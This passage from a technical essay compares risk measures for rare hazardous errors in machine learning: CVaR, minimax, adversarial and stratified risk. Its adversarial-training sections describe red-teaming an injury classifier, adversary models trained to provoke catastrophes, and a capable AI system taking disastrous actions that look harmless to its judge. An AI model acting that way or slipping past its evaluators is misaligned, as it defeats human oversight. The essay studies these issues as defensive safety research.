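as Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove. A lower error rate can never mean a higher CVaR. If some candidate classifier has an error rate below α, the classifiers with the lowest CVaR are precisely those with the lowest error rate. If none does, every candidate scores 1 and the criterion cannot choose between them.

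In the running example, if the developer counts errors, the CVaR at α = 5% is 0.200 for Model A and 0.220 for Model B. At α = 0.1%, it is 1 for both. No value of α gives Model B a lower CVaR than Model A.

Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, reached a similar result for another large class of DRO methods, in which the adversary can choose any distribution within a fixed f-divergence of the original. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. Hu and colleagues prove that with the 0-or-1 loss, the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate, so minimising one minimises the other.

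The reason is that an adversary who faces only right and wrong answers can only shift probability from the right ones to the wrong ones, and how far it can go depends only on the size of the two groups. One common f-divergence averages the squared gap between the ratio and 1. If the adversary may use a divergence of up to 1, an error rate of p becomes p + √(p(1 − p)). Model A's rate then rises from 1.00% to 10.95% and Model B's from 1.10% to 11.53%, so the robust figures still favor Model A.

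One reply is to use a graded loss, which distinguishes between errors. Developers seldom train on the 0-or-1 loss anyway, because its jump between values makes it hard to minimise. They use a smoother substitute that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Holland and Tanabe cite a proof that one version of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can, already minimises a CVaR. The loss in that version is how far an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

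This solves the mathematical problem, but it doesn't ensure that hazard errors reach the tail. The tail of a confidence-based loss contains the inputs on which the model is most confidently wrong, and these may be harmless or even mislabelled. Statisticians who worry about bad data often discard the largest losses instead, and Holland and Tanabe describe an "inverted" CVaR that averages the lowest losses for this purpose. Neither formula can distinguish a large loss that signals a real problem from one caused by a data error. To be sure that hazard errors reach the tail, a developer must give them a higher loss, which requires the same information about costs as cost-sensitive learning. A rough figure is enough, however, because Model B has the lower CVaR at α = 0.1% for any hazard cost above 1.

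The other reply is to randomise. Zhai and colleagues consider a model that picks one of several classifiers at random for each input. Its loss on an input is its probability of error there, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. They prove that the CVaR of such a model is never higher than that of a deterministic classifier with the same average error rate, and it can be much lower. Suppose ten classifiers each err on a different 1% of inputs. Each has a CVaR of 1 at α = 1%. A model that chooses among the ten at random errs with probability 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs, so its average error rate is still 1%, but its CVaR is 0.1.

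The value of that improvement depends on who suffers the errors. A customer who uses the system every day is better off facing a 10% chance of an error each time than a certain error. If a single error is a disaster, randomizing does not change the expected number of disasters. The gain comes from averaging over the random choice before measuring the tail. Someone who recorded the errors that actually occurred would again find a 1% error rate and a CVaR of 1.

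### How few cases inform the estimate

Estimating CVaR also takes more data than estimating the mean. In a sample of n cases, only about αn lie in the tail, and the rest help only to locate its boundary.

Suppose a developer tests both models on 100,000 inputs and computes the CVaR at α = 0.1% from the worst 100 cases. If k of them are hazard errors and the rest are routine errors, the estimate is 1 + 0.99k. For Model A it can be 1.00, 1.99 or 2.98, but not close to the true value of 1.495. The estimate is 1.00 in the 61% of samples where Model A makes no hazard error, and in 99% of samples for Model B. The developer would therefore see a tie in about three tests out of five, even though the models' failure rates on hazards differ by a factor of 50.

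Liu and colleagues provide guarantees for a family of risk measures at once. They estimate the full distribution of losses by recording, for every threshold, the share of examples with a loss at or below it. They then bound the largest gap between this estimated curve and the true one across all thresholds and candidate models. The bound depends on what they call permutation complexity, the number of different orderings needed to sort the examples by loss under every candidate. For a finite set of candidates, the gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as the error in the mean does. The guarantee applies to any measure that changes little when the curve does, including the mean, CVaR and many spectral measures. A developer can therefore compare several of them on the same data.

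A small gap between the estimated and true curves can affect the CVaR much more than the mean. If losses run from 0 to M, a gap of ε can change the mean by up to Mε and the CVaR by up to Mε/α. For a single model tested on 100,000 examples, a standard result puts the gap at no more than about 0.0043 with 95% confidence. With losses of up to 100, the mean is then accurate to within 0.43 and the CVaR at α = 5% to within 8.6. At α = 0.1% the margin is 430, which is uninformative because the CVaR cannot exceed 100. These are worst-case margins, and real estimates usually do better, but the data are still least informative at the small values of α needed to isolate a rare hazard.

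### CVaR as a score for language models

Developers can use CVaR to judge a finished model even if they trained it to minimize average loss. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare the social harm in the answers of 11 language models. Each model received the same 901 prompts on sensitive subjects, many of them built to reveal prejudice. Three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without being shown which model had written it.

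To turn these scores into a loss, the researchers first combined the judges' scores for each kind of harm using the tilted-risk formula with γ set to 5, which gives a high score more weight than an average would. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the result is 0.78 instead of 0.33. They then merged the four kinds of harm into a single score H between 0 and 1 and took −log(1 − H) as the loss, which is 2.3 when H is 0.9 and 6.9 when H is 0.999.

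The logarithm does a lot of the work. On the original scale, ten of the 11 models had a CVaR between 0.96 and 1.00 at α = 5%, so bunched together that the score was of little use, much as CVaR sticks at 1 under the 0-or-1 loss. On the logarithmic scale the models spread out. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Mean loss | CVaR at α = 5% | 95% interval for the CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
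| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Abhishek and colleagues' 11 models rank almost the same by CVaR as by mean. Only one adjacent pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changes places, and their intervals overlap. The researchers nevertheless conclude that averages hide the worst behaviour, and report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their results don't support this, because any model with at least twice another's CVaR also has at least 2.8 times its mean. They also present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that changes when the tail is considered, but these two rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The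 mean separates the models proportionally more than CVaR does, since the highest mean is almost 14 times the lowest and the highest CVaR is five times the lowest.

They recommend using CVaR as a filter that excludes any model whose score exceeds a set tolerance. A tolerance of 4 would admit five of the 11 models, and a limit of 0.6 on the mean would admit the same five. On these prompts, CVaR adds very little information beyond the average, though it could matter more for models with differently shaped loss distributions.

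The researchers resampled the prompts 10,000 times and found that 44 of the 55 pairs of models had clearly different CVaRs. They advise sorting models into tiers instead of a strict order. Changing α to 10% or 2.5% swapped the order of only one pair. Leaving out either the Anthropic or the Google judge had a slightly larger effect, moving several models in the ranking, and both judges were also among the models tested. A refusal can also get a low harm score, so a model may look safe because it is unhelpful.

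The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, and all 901 were chosen because they were sensitive. How often people ask such questions in ordinary use is unknown, so a share α of this collection does not correspond to a share α of real cases. A hazard that users meet once in 100,000 inputs might make up a tenth of the prompts in a collection like this, or none.

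## Guarding against the worst case

CVaR at a small α gives hazard errors more weight than expected cost does, but it still depends on how many there are, so Model A, which makes more of them, scores worse than Model B. For the gravest failures, some researchers want to disregard probability altogether. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes settings where the aim is to avoid even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use. On this view, a model is acceptable only if no input it could meet, however rare, would make it fail catastrophically.

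### Wald's minimax rule

The idea goes back to *Statistical Decision Functions*, in which Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who does not know which of several distributions produces the data. Wald defined a decision procedure's risk under each distribution as its expected loss plus the expected cost of making the observations. An experimenter who knows how probable each distribution is can average these risks and choose the procedure with the lowest average. Often these probabilities do not exist, or the experimenter does not know them. Wald thought it generally reasonable then to use the minimax rule, which chooses the procedure whose highest risk is lowest.

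Suppose the developer in the running example knows only that between one in a million and one in 1,000 inputs are hazards. If an error on a hazard has a loss of 100, both models have their highest expected loss when hazards are most common, about 0.060 per input for Model A and 0.012 for Model B. Model B is therefore the minimax choice, although Model A would have the lower expected loss if hazards were rarer than about one in 49,000.

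Each of those figures is still an average over inputs. The rule takes the maximum only over the distributions that the developer cannot choose between. Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the minimax procedure is the one that someone with the least favourable beliefs would choose to minimise average risk. Those are the beliefs under which the lowest achievable average risk is highest. In the example, they are certainty that one input in 1,000 is a hazard.

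Acting as if that figure were certain is questionable when a developer has no evidence for it. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of his subject and held that careful study leads back to personal probabilities. Even so, Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin* finds that maximin, the version of the rule for payoffs, dominates modern robust optimisation despite its obvious limitations.

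Worst-case risk also drops the average over inputs, which Wald's rule keeps. The two agree if, for every admissible input, some possible distribution always produces that input. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) similarly treats minimising the highest loss on any training example as an extreme case of DRO, in which the adversary may put all the probability on one example.

### The highest loss on the training set

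A developer cannot list every admissible input, but can look for the highest loss in a sample. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) compares training that minimises this maximum with training that minimises the average. If some model has zero loss on every example, it minimises both. The difference appears when training stops before reaching zero loss. A model with a low average loss may still fail on every hazardous example. With the 0-or-1 loss, a maximum below 1 means that the model makes no errors on the sample.

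Their method is a game between a sampler and a learner. Half the time, the sampler picks a training example at random from the whole set. The other half, it picks according to weights, and an example's weight grows whenever the learner gets it wrong. The learner updates on each example it receives, and the sampler keeps returning to difficult examples until the learner gets them right.

Theorists have often argued that the last fraction of training error is not worth removing, because the gain is smaller than the error from having a finite sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give a counterexample in which some inputs are typical and others are rare. The developer wants an error rate of at most ε on each kind, but the sample mixes them, and rare inputs make up only a share λ. If λ is smaller than ε, a model can have an average error rate of at most ε and still fail on every rare input.

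Learning the rare inputs from scratch would take on the order of 1/(λε) examples, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the set of candidate models. The two researchers prove that far fewer can be enough. Their proof assumes that some candidate makes no errors, and the saving depends on two conditions:

- The typical examples must rule out most of the candidates, so that the rare examples only have to decide among the survivors.
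- Each survivor must either have an error rate of at most ε on rare inputs or one above a much larger number, c.

The rare inputs then require only about 1/(λc) examples, multiplied by a smaller complexity factor.

Face detection illustrates this. A detector can learn about ellipses, eyes, noses and mouths from ordinary photographs, but these may not settle whether a watermelon with eye-like marks is a face. If every wrong rule that fits the ordinary photographs fails on at least an eighth of the odd ones, a handful of odd ones will be enough to rule it out. For hazards at one in 100,000 and a target of 1%, learning from scratch takes 10 million inputs, containing about 100 hazards, before the complexity factor. With c at one eighth, this falls to 800,000 inputs and about eight hazards. But the gap between ε and c is a property of the problem, and a developer may have no way to check it.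 If one wrong rule that fits the ordinary photographs fails on only 2% of hazards, c can be no more than 2%, and most of the saving is lost.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tried the method on about 274,000 image crops, 28,000 of them showing faces. It reached zero training error after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training still had an error rate of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. On held-out crops, the error rate was 0.14% for their method and 0.35% for ordinary training. Ordinary training slows down because, at a training error rate of 0.13%, the network already gets 768 of every 769 examples right and learns little from them. To make a perfect score possible, the researchers had first removed every crop that an earlier network misclassified, which probably took out difficult crops as well as mislabelled ones. They also did not measure errors on unusual faces separately. The experiment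 is therefore good evidence that the method trains faster, but only indirect evidence about how it handles rare inputs.

A single outlier, such as a wrongly labelled example, can make the result meaningless, because the model with the lowest maximum loss must fit the mistake too. One remedy is to train on a smaller random sample, small enough to miss the outliers but large enough to include some rare examples. In Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's worked case, this fails at most 3% of the time if the data contain about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier. In the running example, 4,600 hazards would take about 460 million inputs, of which only one could have a wrong label. Another remedy lets the algorithm ignore a fixed number of examples, but if the sample contains no more hazards than that, the algorithm may ignore them all.

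### Expected, worst-case and adversarial risk

A perfect score on the training set leaves open what happens on all the inputs outside it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set two other measures beside the expected risk:

worst-case risk = max over every possible (x, y) of L(h(x), y)

adversarial risk = E[max over x′ near x of L(h(x′), y)]

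A developer can estimate the expected risk by averaging over a test sample, but no similar method works for the worst-case risk. The time an exhaustive search takes can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and the search requires the correct answer for every input, which is what the model is being trained to predict. Adversarial risk avoids both problems by limiting the search to a small neighbourhood of each test input. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the correct answer is the same throughout it.

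Adversarial risk is only a lower bound on worst-case risk, because an average of local maxima cannot exceed the overall maximum. Developers estimate it with a search that may miss the worst point in a neighbourhood, so the reported figure can be lower still. Suppose a model has no loss on ordinary inputs, but 1% of them have a very improbable variant nearby on which the loss is 100. The expected risk is about 0, the adversarial risk is 1 and the worst-case risk is 100. A search that finds half of the bad variants would give an estimate of 0.5 for the adversarial risk.

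Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to a search procedure as the gap between the model's true adversarial risk and the procedure's estimate of it. A model can score well because it has few failures or because its failures are hard for the procedure to find. When the researchers applied a stronger search to several recently published defences for image classifiers, accuracy fell to near zero.

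Adversarial risk takes the maximum loss around each input but still averages over the inputs, so it discounts rare hazards exactly as expected risk does, unless they lie close to routine inputs. In the running example, if every hazard input has a nearby variant with a loss of 100, this adds 0.001 to the adversarial risk. An ordinary error near one routine input in 1,000 adds the same amount.

### Searching for catastrophes before they happen

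A more direct approach is to look for catastrophic inputs, wherever they may be, and train on them. In a simple formal model of learning with catastrophes, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript, real or invented, to a catastrophe oracle, such as a safety analyst, who decides whether it is catastrophic. The agent cannot consult the oracle while acting because there is no time to wait for a review.

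The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could reasonably expect it to cope. The model assumes that at least one policy, or way of acting, never produces a catastrophic transcript whatever happens.

An agent's performance is measured by its probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward it earns if none occurs. Measuring reward is necessary because an agent that refuses every task will usually avoid catastrophe. The standard for reward is what the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision would earn.

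With unlimited use of the oracle, the developer can run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If any transcript is catastrophic, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and restarts the search. The agent acts for real only after a complete search finds no catastrophes. If the agent learns competently, this process eventually ends, because each catastrophe found helps teach it a catastrophe-free policy. How often an input occurs doesn't affect whether the search finds it. Random testing would take 200,000 inputs on average to reveal one of Model A's hazard errors, while a search that tried hazards directly would find one after about two.

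Nobody can search every environment, so in practice a second model, the adversary, takes the place of the environment during training. The adversary gets a reward of +1 if the transcript is catastrophic and −1 if it isn't, so it learns where the agent is weak. Each catastrophe it causes is added to the agent's training data. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent proceeds to a real episode. The hope is that if a model trained to cause catastrophes can't cause one, an environment that isn't designed to do so won't either. Whether this holds depends on the quality of the adversary, just as a reported adversarial risk depends on the search procedure.

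The oracle is another weak point. A person can judge the transcripts of a simple system, but a more capable system might take a disastrous action that looks harmless. The judge would then need to be more competent than the system being judged, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

### A cost that does not grow with rarity

A mathematical version of the problem shows how much a directed search can save. It treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly tries one of several options and sees the result. The learner first goes through a practice phase, where catastrophes do no harm because they are simulated or only judged by people, and then commits to one option.

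Let τ be the catastrophe rate the developer will tolerate. Each option's payoff is its reward minus the ratio of its catastrophe risk to τ. If τ is one in a million, a catastrophe lowers the payoff by a million. The number of trials a standard bandit algorithm needs grows with the square of the range of payoffs, so it grows roughly as 1/τ². Even the simplest plan, trying an option until a catastrophe would probably have occurred at rate τ, takes about 1/τ trials.

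Two changes make the number of trials independent of τ. First, the learner practises on inputs drawn from the developer's guess at where catastrophes happen, as well as on ordinary inputs. To correct for meeting these inputs too often, it multiplies each penalty by the ratio of the input's real probability to its probability under the guess. Second, it caps the penalty at a(b + ε), where b is the highest reward, ε is the shortfall the developer will accept, and a is the largest factor by which the guess understates the share of catastrophes on any input. With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 10, payoffs run from −11 to 1 instead of from −1,000,000 to 1.

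The cap does no harm if at least one option carries no risk. An option dangerous enough to reach the cap is too much worse than the safe one to be acceptable, so the learner can reject it without finding out exactly how dangerous it is. The saving depends entirely on the guess. If the guess gives zero probability to an input on which some option is catastrophic, no finite value of a works and the guarantee no longer holds. The method therefore helps with hazards that somebody has at least vaguely foreseen.

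A later version lets the learner decide at each step whether to practise or to act. Over T steps, the number of practice steps grows as T to the power 5/6, so the share spent on practice shrinks as T grows, whatever the value of τ. But the learner needs overestimates of how often it should check for catastrophes, and the total of these overestimates must not be too high.

Guarding against the worst case is harder when a learner has no safe place to practise. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a 99.999% chance per round comes to only 37% over 100,000 rounds. Their learner may ask a mentor what to do, and they prove that, in general, any method either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a program could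 learn when mistakes are harmless, the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also compares the learner with the mentor, so its guarantee offers less protection if the mentor mishandles hazards.

### An early test

Paul Christiano, who had framed the problem in terms of an oracle and an adversary, proposed a project that Ziegler and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, carried out. They tried adversarial training on a small task that stood in for a high-stakes one. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury, and letting one through counted as a catastrophe.

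The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, a tenth of which contained injuries. Three rounds of adversarial training followed. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, a language model paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with software that suggested wording changes. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far, removing enough ordinary excerpts to keep the total constant.

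| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The time to find a failure doubled, but contractors could still find one in less than half an hour. The remaining failures seemed milder, with injuries implied rather than described, though only one researcher judged this, rating ten examples per classifier. When the researchers used the software themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the contractors' times probably overstate how robust the classifier was.

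The random test showed no benefit from adversarial training, because the original classifier was already so reliable on ordinary excerpts that a sample of 100,033 was too small to detect an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a strict threshold, which rejected any excerpt with a score above about 0.2%. The filter rejected roughly a quarter of harmless excerpts, yet human raters liked its output almost as much as unfiltered text, because the language model could write another sentence. A medical system usually can't replace a difficult patient with an easier one, so a strict threshold may not work as well for other tasks.

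Later work has reduced failures without eliminating them. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a system that groups a model's errors into types and learns which types to retrain on. Accuracy on ANLI, a language test that people wrote to defeat earlier models, rose from 75.04% to 80.95%, so the model still got almost one answer in five wrong. According to *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), adversarial training has made language models harder to misuse, but the range of possible inputs is vast and varied. A model may also learn to begin its response with a refusal without learning to recover when a response begins unsafely, and an ordinary evaluation will not reveal this gap.

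The 2026 review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* concludes that red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures before release, regularly misses some. It cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. These results show that existing searches are far from complete, but they don't refute the argument that a complete search would work.

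### When the worst case cannot choose

In the running example, Model A and Model B have the same worst-case risk, 100, because each fails on at least one hazard input. A model that failed on one hazard in a billion would also score 100, as would a model that was wrong about every input. A developer can use the criterion to reject all of these models, but if one of them has to be used, the criterion gives no reason to prefer Model B. Breaking the tie by counting hazard errors would reintroduce probability.

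Demanding a model that never fails doesn't help if no such model exists. If the oracle judges only by outcomes and the environment can do anything, then for any catastrophic outcome, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, a diagnostic model cannot save a patient whose fatal illness doesn't show on scans, so no model can pass a test that requires every patient to survive.

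This is why the oracle judges decisions, checking whether the evidence called for a different diagnosis. By that standard, a failure-free policy may exist even though patients still die. Judging decisions is harder, however, because the oracle must know what a competent decision would have been. If two conditions look identical on a scan and each requires a treatment that is fatal for the other, even a perfect oracle has to accept some fatal choices as blameless. Deciding which ones usually requires estimating how likely each condition was.

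Restricting the admissible inputs also helps. A postcode reader, for example, need not be able to read a fire-damaged envelope. But excluding implausible inputs still relies on probability, in a cruder form, because inputs just inside the boundary count in full while those just outside are ignored. In the running example, a boundary at one in 10,000 would exclude all hazards, and a boundary at one in a million would make them the only inputs that mattered.

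### Tolerating a small chance of failure

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the demand for perfection around each input. They alter an input at random many times, usually by small changes to the pixels of an image. The model fails on that input only if it gets more than a share ρ of the altered versions wrong:

P[h(x + δ) ≠ y] > ρ

Here δ is the random alteration. At ρ = 0, the model may fail only on alterations whose combined probability is zero, so the criterion is close to adversarial risk. For other losses, Robey and colleagues replace the highest loss around an input with the VaR of the loss over its alterations. They train on the corresponding CVaR, with α = ρ, because it is easier to minimise.

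Even a tiny tolerance can make a large difference. In a simple problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points, the extra error from requiring robustness provably vanishes as the number of dimensions grows for any tolerance ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0. This is because in many dimensions, almost no random alteration points in the one direction that would carry an input across the boundary between the classes. In some constructed cases, complete protection also takes more training data than ordinary learning, while protection with a small tolerance does not.

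Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, show the drawback of the tolerance. The adversarial training method DALE did best under a deliberate search for harmful alterations.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images with at least 99% of random alterations correct | Accuracy under a deliberate search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
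| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Robey and colleagues' method is clearly the best of the three when alterations arise by chance, and it loses little accuracy on unaltered images. It is useless against someone who looks for the worst alteration. Adversarial training gives some protection in both cases, and *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, reports that it often protects against random alterations as a by-product. Whether a tolerance is safe therefore depends on whether failures arise by chance or are caused by an opponent.

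The tolerance ρ also covers only alterations of a given input, so it does not limit how often a model fails on hazards. A developer could instead set a tolerance for failures in actual use. A billion inputs contain about 10,000 hazards, so a 99% chance of handling all of them without an error requires an error rate on hazards of about one in a million. Model B's rate is 10,000 times too high and Model A's is 500,000 times too high. Neither is acceptable, but the developer can now tell that Model B is closer by a factor of 50. The bandit analysis makes the same compromise when it divides the risk of catastrophe by τ. This penalty is an expected loss in which a catastrophe has weight 1/τ, so a developer who adopts it has returned to cost-sensitive learning with a very large weight on catastrophes.

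## Measuring risk separately for each kind of input

Expected cost, CVaR and worst-case risk each reduce a model's performance to one number, so each needs some rule for how far good routine performance can make up for failures on hazards. The fourth answer refuses the trade. A developer divides the inputs into named strata and works out the expected risk within each one:

R_g(h) = E[L(h(x), y) | x belongs to stratum g]

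Multiplying each of these figures by the probability of its stratum and adding them up would give the ordinary expected risk. Stratified risk leaves out that step, and the worst-stratum risk is simply the highest R_g. With the running example's cost of 100 for a hazard error, the figures are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per routine input | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Expected cost per hazard input | 50 | 1 |
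| Worst-stratum risk | 50 | 1 |

These numbers stay the same whether hazards turn up once in 100,000 inputs or once in a billion, as long as the models' error rates don't change. They also reflect how often each model fails on hazards, unlike the worst-case risk, which is 100 for both models.

Per-stratum risks also work when every error has the same loss. If the developer counts errors, the worst-stratum risk is 50% for Model A and 1.1% for Model B. CVaR is never lower for Model B under that loss, because its adversary can select individual errors. An adversary who must select a whole stratum also gets its correct answers.

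### Reporting, minimising and limiting

A developer can do three things with these figures, and the least ambitious is to publish them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises evaluating a model separately on relevant subsets of images, such as those from particular scanners or groups of patients, and describes this as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The test data must therefore record which subset each image belongs to. With the separate figures, a hospital could see that there is a choice to make between Models A and B, which it couldn't tell from the overall error rates of 1.0005% and 1.1000%. To make that choice, it would still need to know how common hazards are and how much harm they do.

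A developer can also train the model to make its worst stratum as good as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call this group DRO. They let the adversary choose any mixture of the strata, and since the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, the adversary can do no better than put all the weight on the worst one. Group DRO therefore minimises

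max over g of E[L(h(x), y) | x belongs to stratum g]

One dataset used by Sagawa and colleagues shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a model can score well on average by recognising the background. Sagawa and colleagues defined four strata, one for each pairing of bird and background, so the model has to cope with a waterbird on land. The developer has to know the stratum of every training example, but the finished model can classify new images without it. How well the training carries over to new data has to be tested.

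The remaining use is to put a limit on one stratum and do as well as possible on the others. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, apply this to classifiers with two classes. The name honours Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who designed statistical tests on the same principle in the 1930s. For the filter that diverts suspected hazards to a person, the problem would be:

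minimise the share of routine inputs diverted, subject to: share of hazards let through ≤ b

This method requires someone to choose the limit b on the hazard error rate, but not to specify how much harm a hazard error does. A limit of 5% would exclude only Model A. A limit of 60% would admit both models, and Model A would be chosen because it makes fewer routine errors. A limit of 0.5% would exclude both.

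A limit still implies a cost for hazards. Under either approach, the best filter diverts an input when inputs like it are at least t times as common among hazards as among routine inputs. With a hazard cost of 100 and hazards at one in 100,000, minimising expected cost gives t of about 1,000. Suppose a limit b gives the same t. If hazards become ten times rarer, the limit and t don't change, but t = 1,000 now corresponds to a hazard cost of 1,000. Keeping the limit therefore means treating each hazard as ten times worse because hazards are ten times rarer. This refusal to discount rare hazards attracts people to stratified risk, but a defender of expected cost would count it as a mistake, since the filter still diverts as many routine inputs to catch a tenth as many hazards.

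A classifier that meets an error limit on the available data may still exceed it on new inputs. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and set the threshold so that the prioritised error was no more than 5% in the data. Only about half of the resulting classifiers kept the true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which tests on different parts of the data in turn, did no better. They propose setting aside some examples of the prioritised class and using the binomial distribution to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of breaking the limit small. With 100 hazards set aside, a limit of 5% and a 5% chance of breaking it, the filter may let through only one of the hundred, whereas simply applying the 5% limit to them would allow five.

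This caution increases the other error. According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), earlier researchers proved that if ERM with the 0-or-1 loss has to stay within the limit with high probability, the other error is not guaranteed to approach its best possible value as data accumulate. Even the ideal classifier may have a high rate of the other error when the classes overlap. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) therefore allows a classifier to leave some cases undecided, and measures errors within each true class among the cases the classifier does decide. Controlling the error over all decided cases together would not be enough, because the overall error can be low while the error for the smaller class is high.

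### Learning many strata at once

Theorists of multi-distribution learning study whether good performance on every stratum requires a full training set for each one. There are k strata, each with its own distribution, and the learner must find a model whose worst-stratum risk is within ε of the lowest that any candidate model achieves. The amount of data needed depends on k, ε and the flexibility of the candidate models. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way.

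Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of examples required in total is:

| How the learner collects data | If some candidate makes no errors | If none does |
|---|---|---|
| An equal batch from every stratum, fixed in advance | dk/ε | dk/ε² |
| In stages, choosing which strata to sample next | (d + k)/ε | (d + k)/ε² |

With 50 strata, d = 1,000, ε = 5% and no perfect candidate, fixed batches require on the order of 20 million examples, while staged sampling requires about 420,000, nearly 98% fewer. Under staged sampling, most of the examples are used to learn all the strata together, so each additional stratum adds little more than the examples needed to check the model on it.

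Avrim Blum and colleagues established the lower figure for the easier case in 2017. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao did the same for the harder case in *On-Demand Sampling* (2022) when the list of candidates H is finite, using roughly (log|H| + k log(k/δ))/ε² examples in total, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For infinite sets, their bound had an extra term, dk/ε. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) removed that term and matched the known lower limit up to logarithmic factors. Peng's *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently gave a bound almost as close to that limit.

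The method is a game between a learner and a sampler, like Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's, except that the sampler weights whole strata instead of single examples. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao noticed that the two players need different amounts of data. The learner needs only one example from the current mixture to improve the model at each step. The sampler needs k examples, one from each stratum, to update the weights, but it can reuse them after the model has changed. Handling these needs separately makes k add to the total number of examples required instead of multiplying it.

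These results assume that the learner can order more examples from any stratum. This matters for hazards, because a developer who can only wait for them to arrive would see 100,000 inputs for each one. The staged sampling also takes time, but *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that a few stages achieve much of the saving. When a perfect candidate exists, three stages of data collection reduce the factor of k on the main term to √k, so with 100 strata the multiplier falls from 100 to about ten.

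A less obvious condition is that, when no candidate is perfect, the efficient methods return a randomised model, like the one Zhai and colleagues considered for CVaR. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k strata and k classifiers, each always wrong on a different stratum and always right on the others. Choosing among them at random gives an error rate of 1/k on every stratum. But if a developer draws one classifier and deploys it, that model is wrong on every input in one stratum. With 100 strata, a guarantee of 1% error on hazards could mean a one-in-100 chance of deploying a model that gets every hazard wrong.

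Larsen and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always produce a single fixed classifier with the same guarantee. They also give an efficient method for cases where an input's correct answer does not depend on its stratum, which seems a reasonable assumption for many hazards. Zhang and colleagues show that requiring one fixed model from the original candidates raises the number of examples needed back to dk/ε² in the hardest cases.

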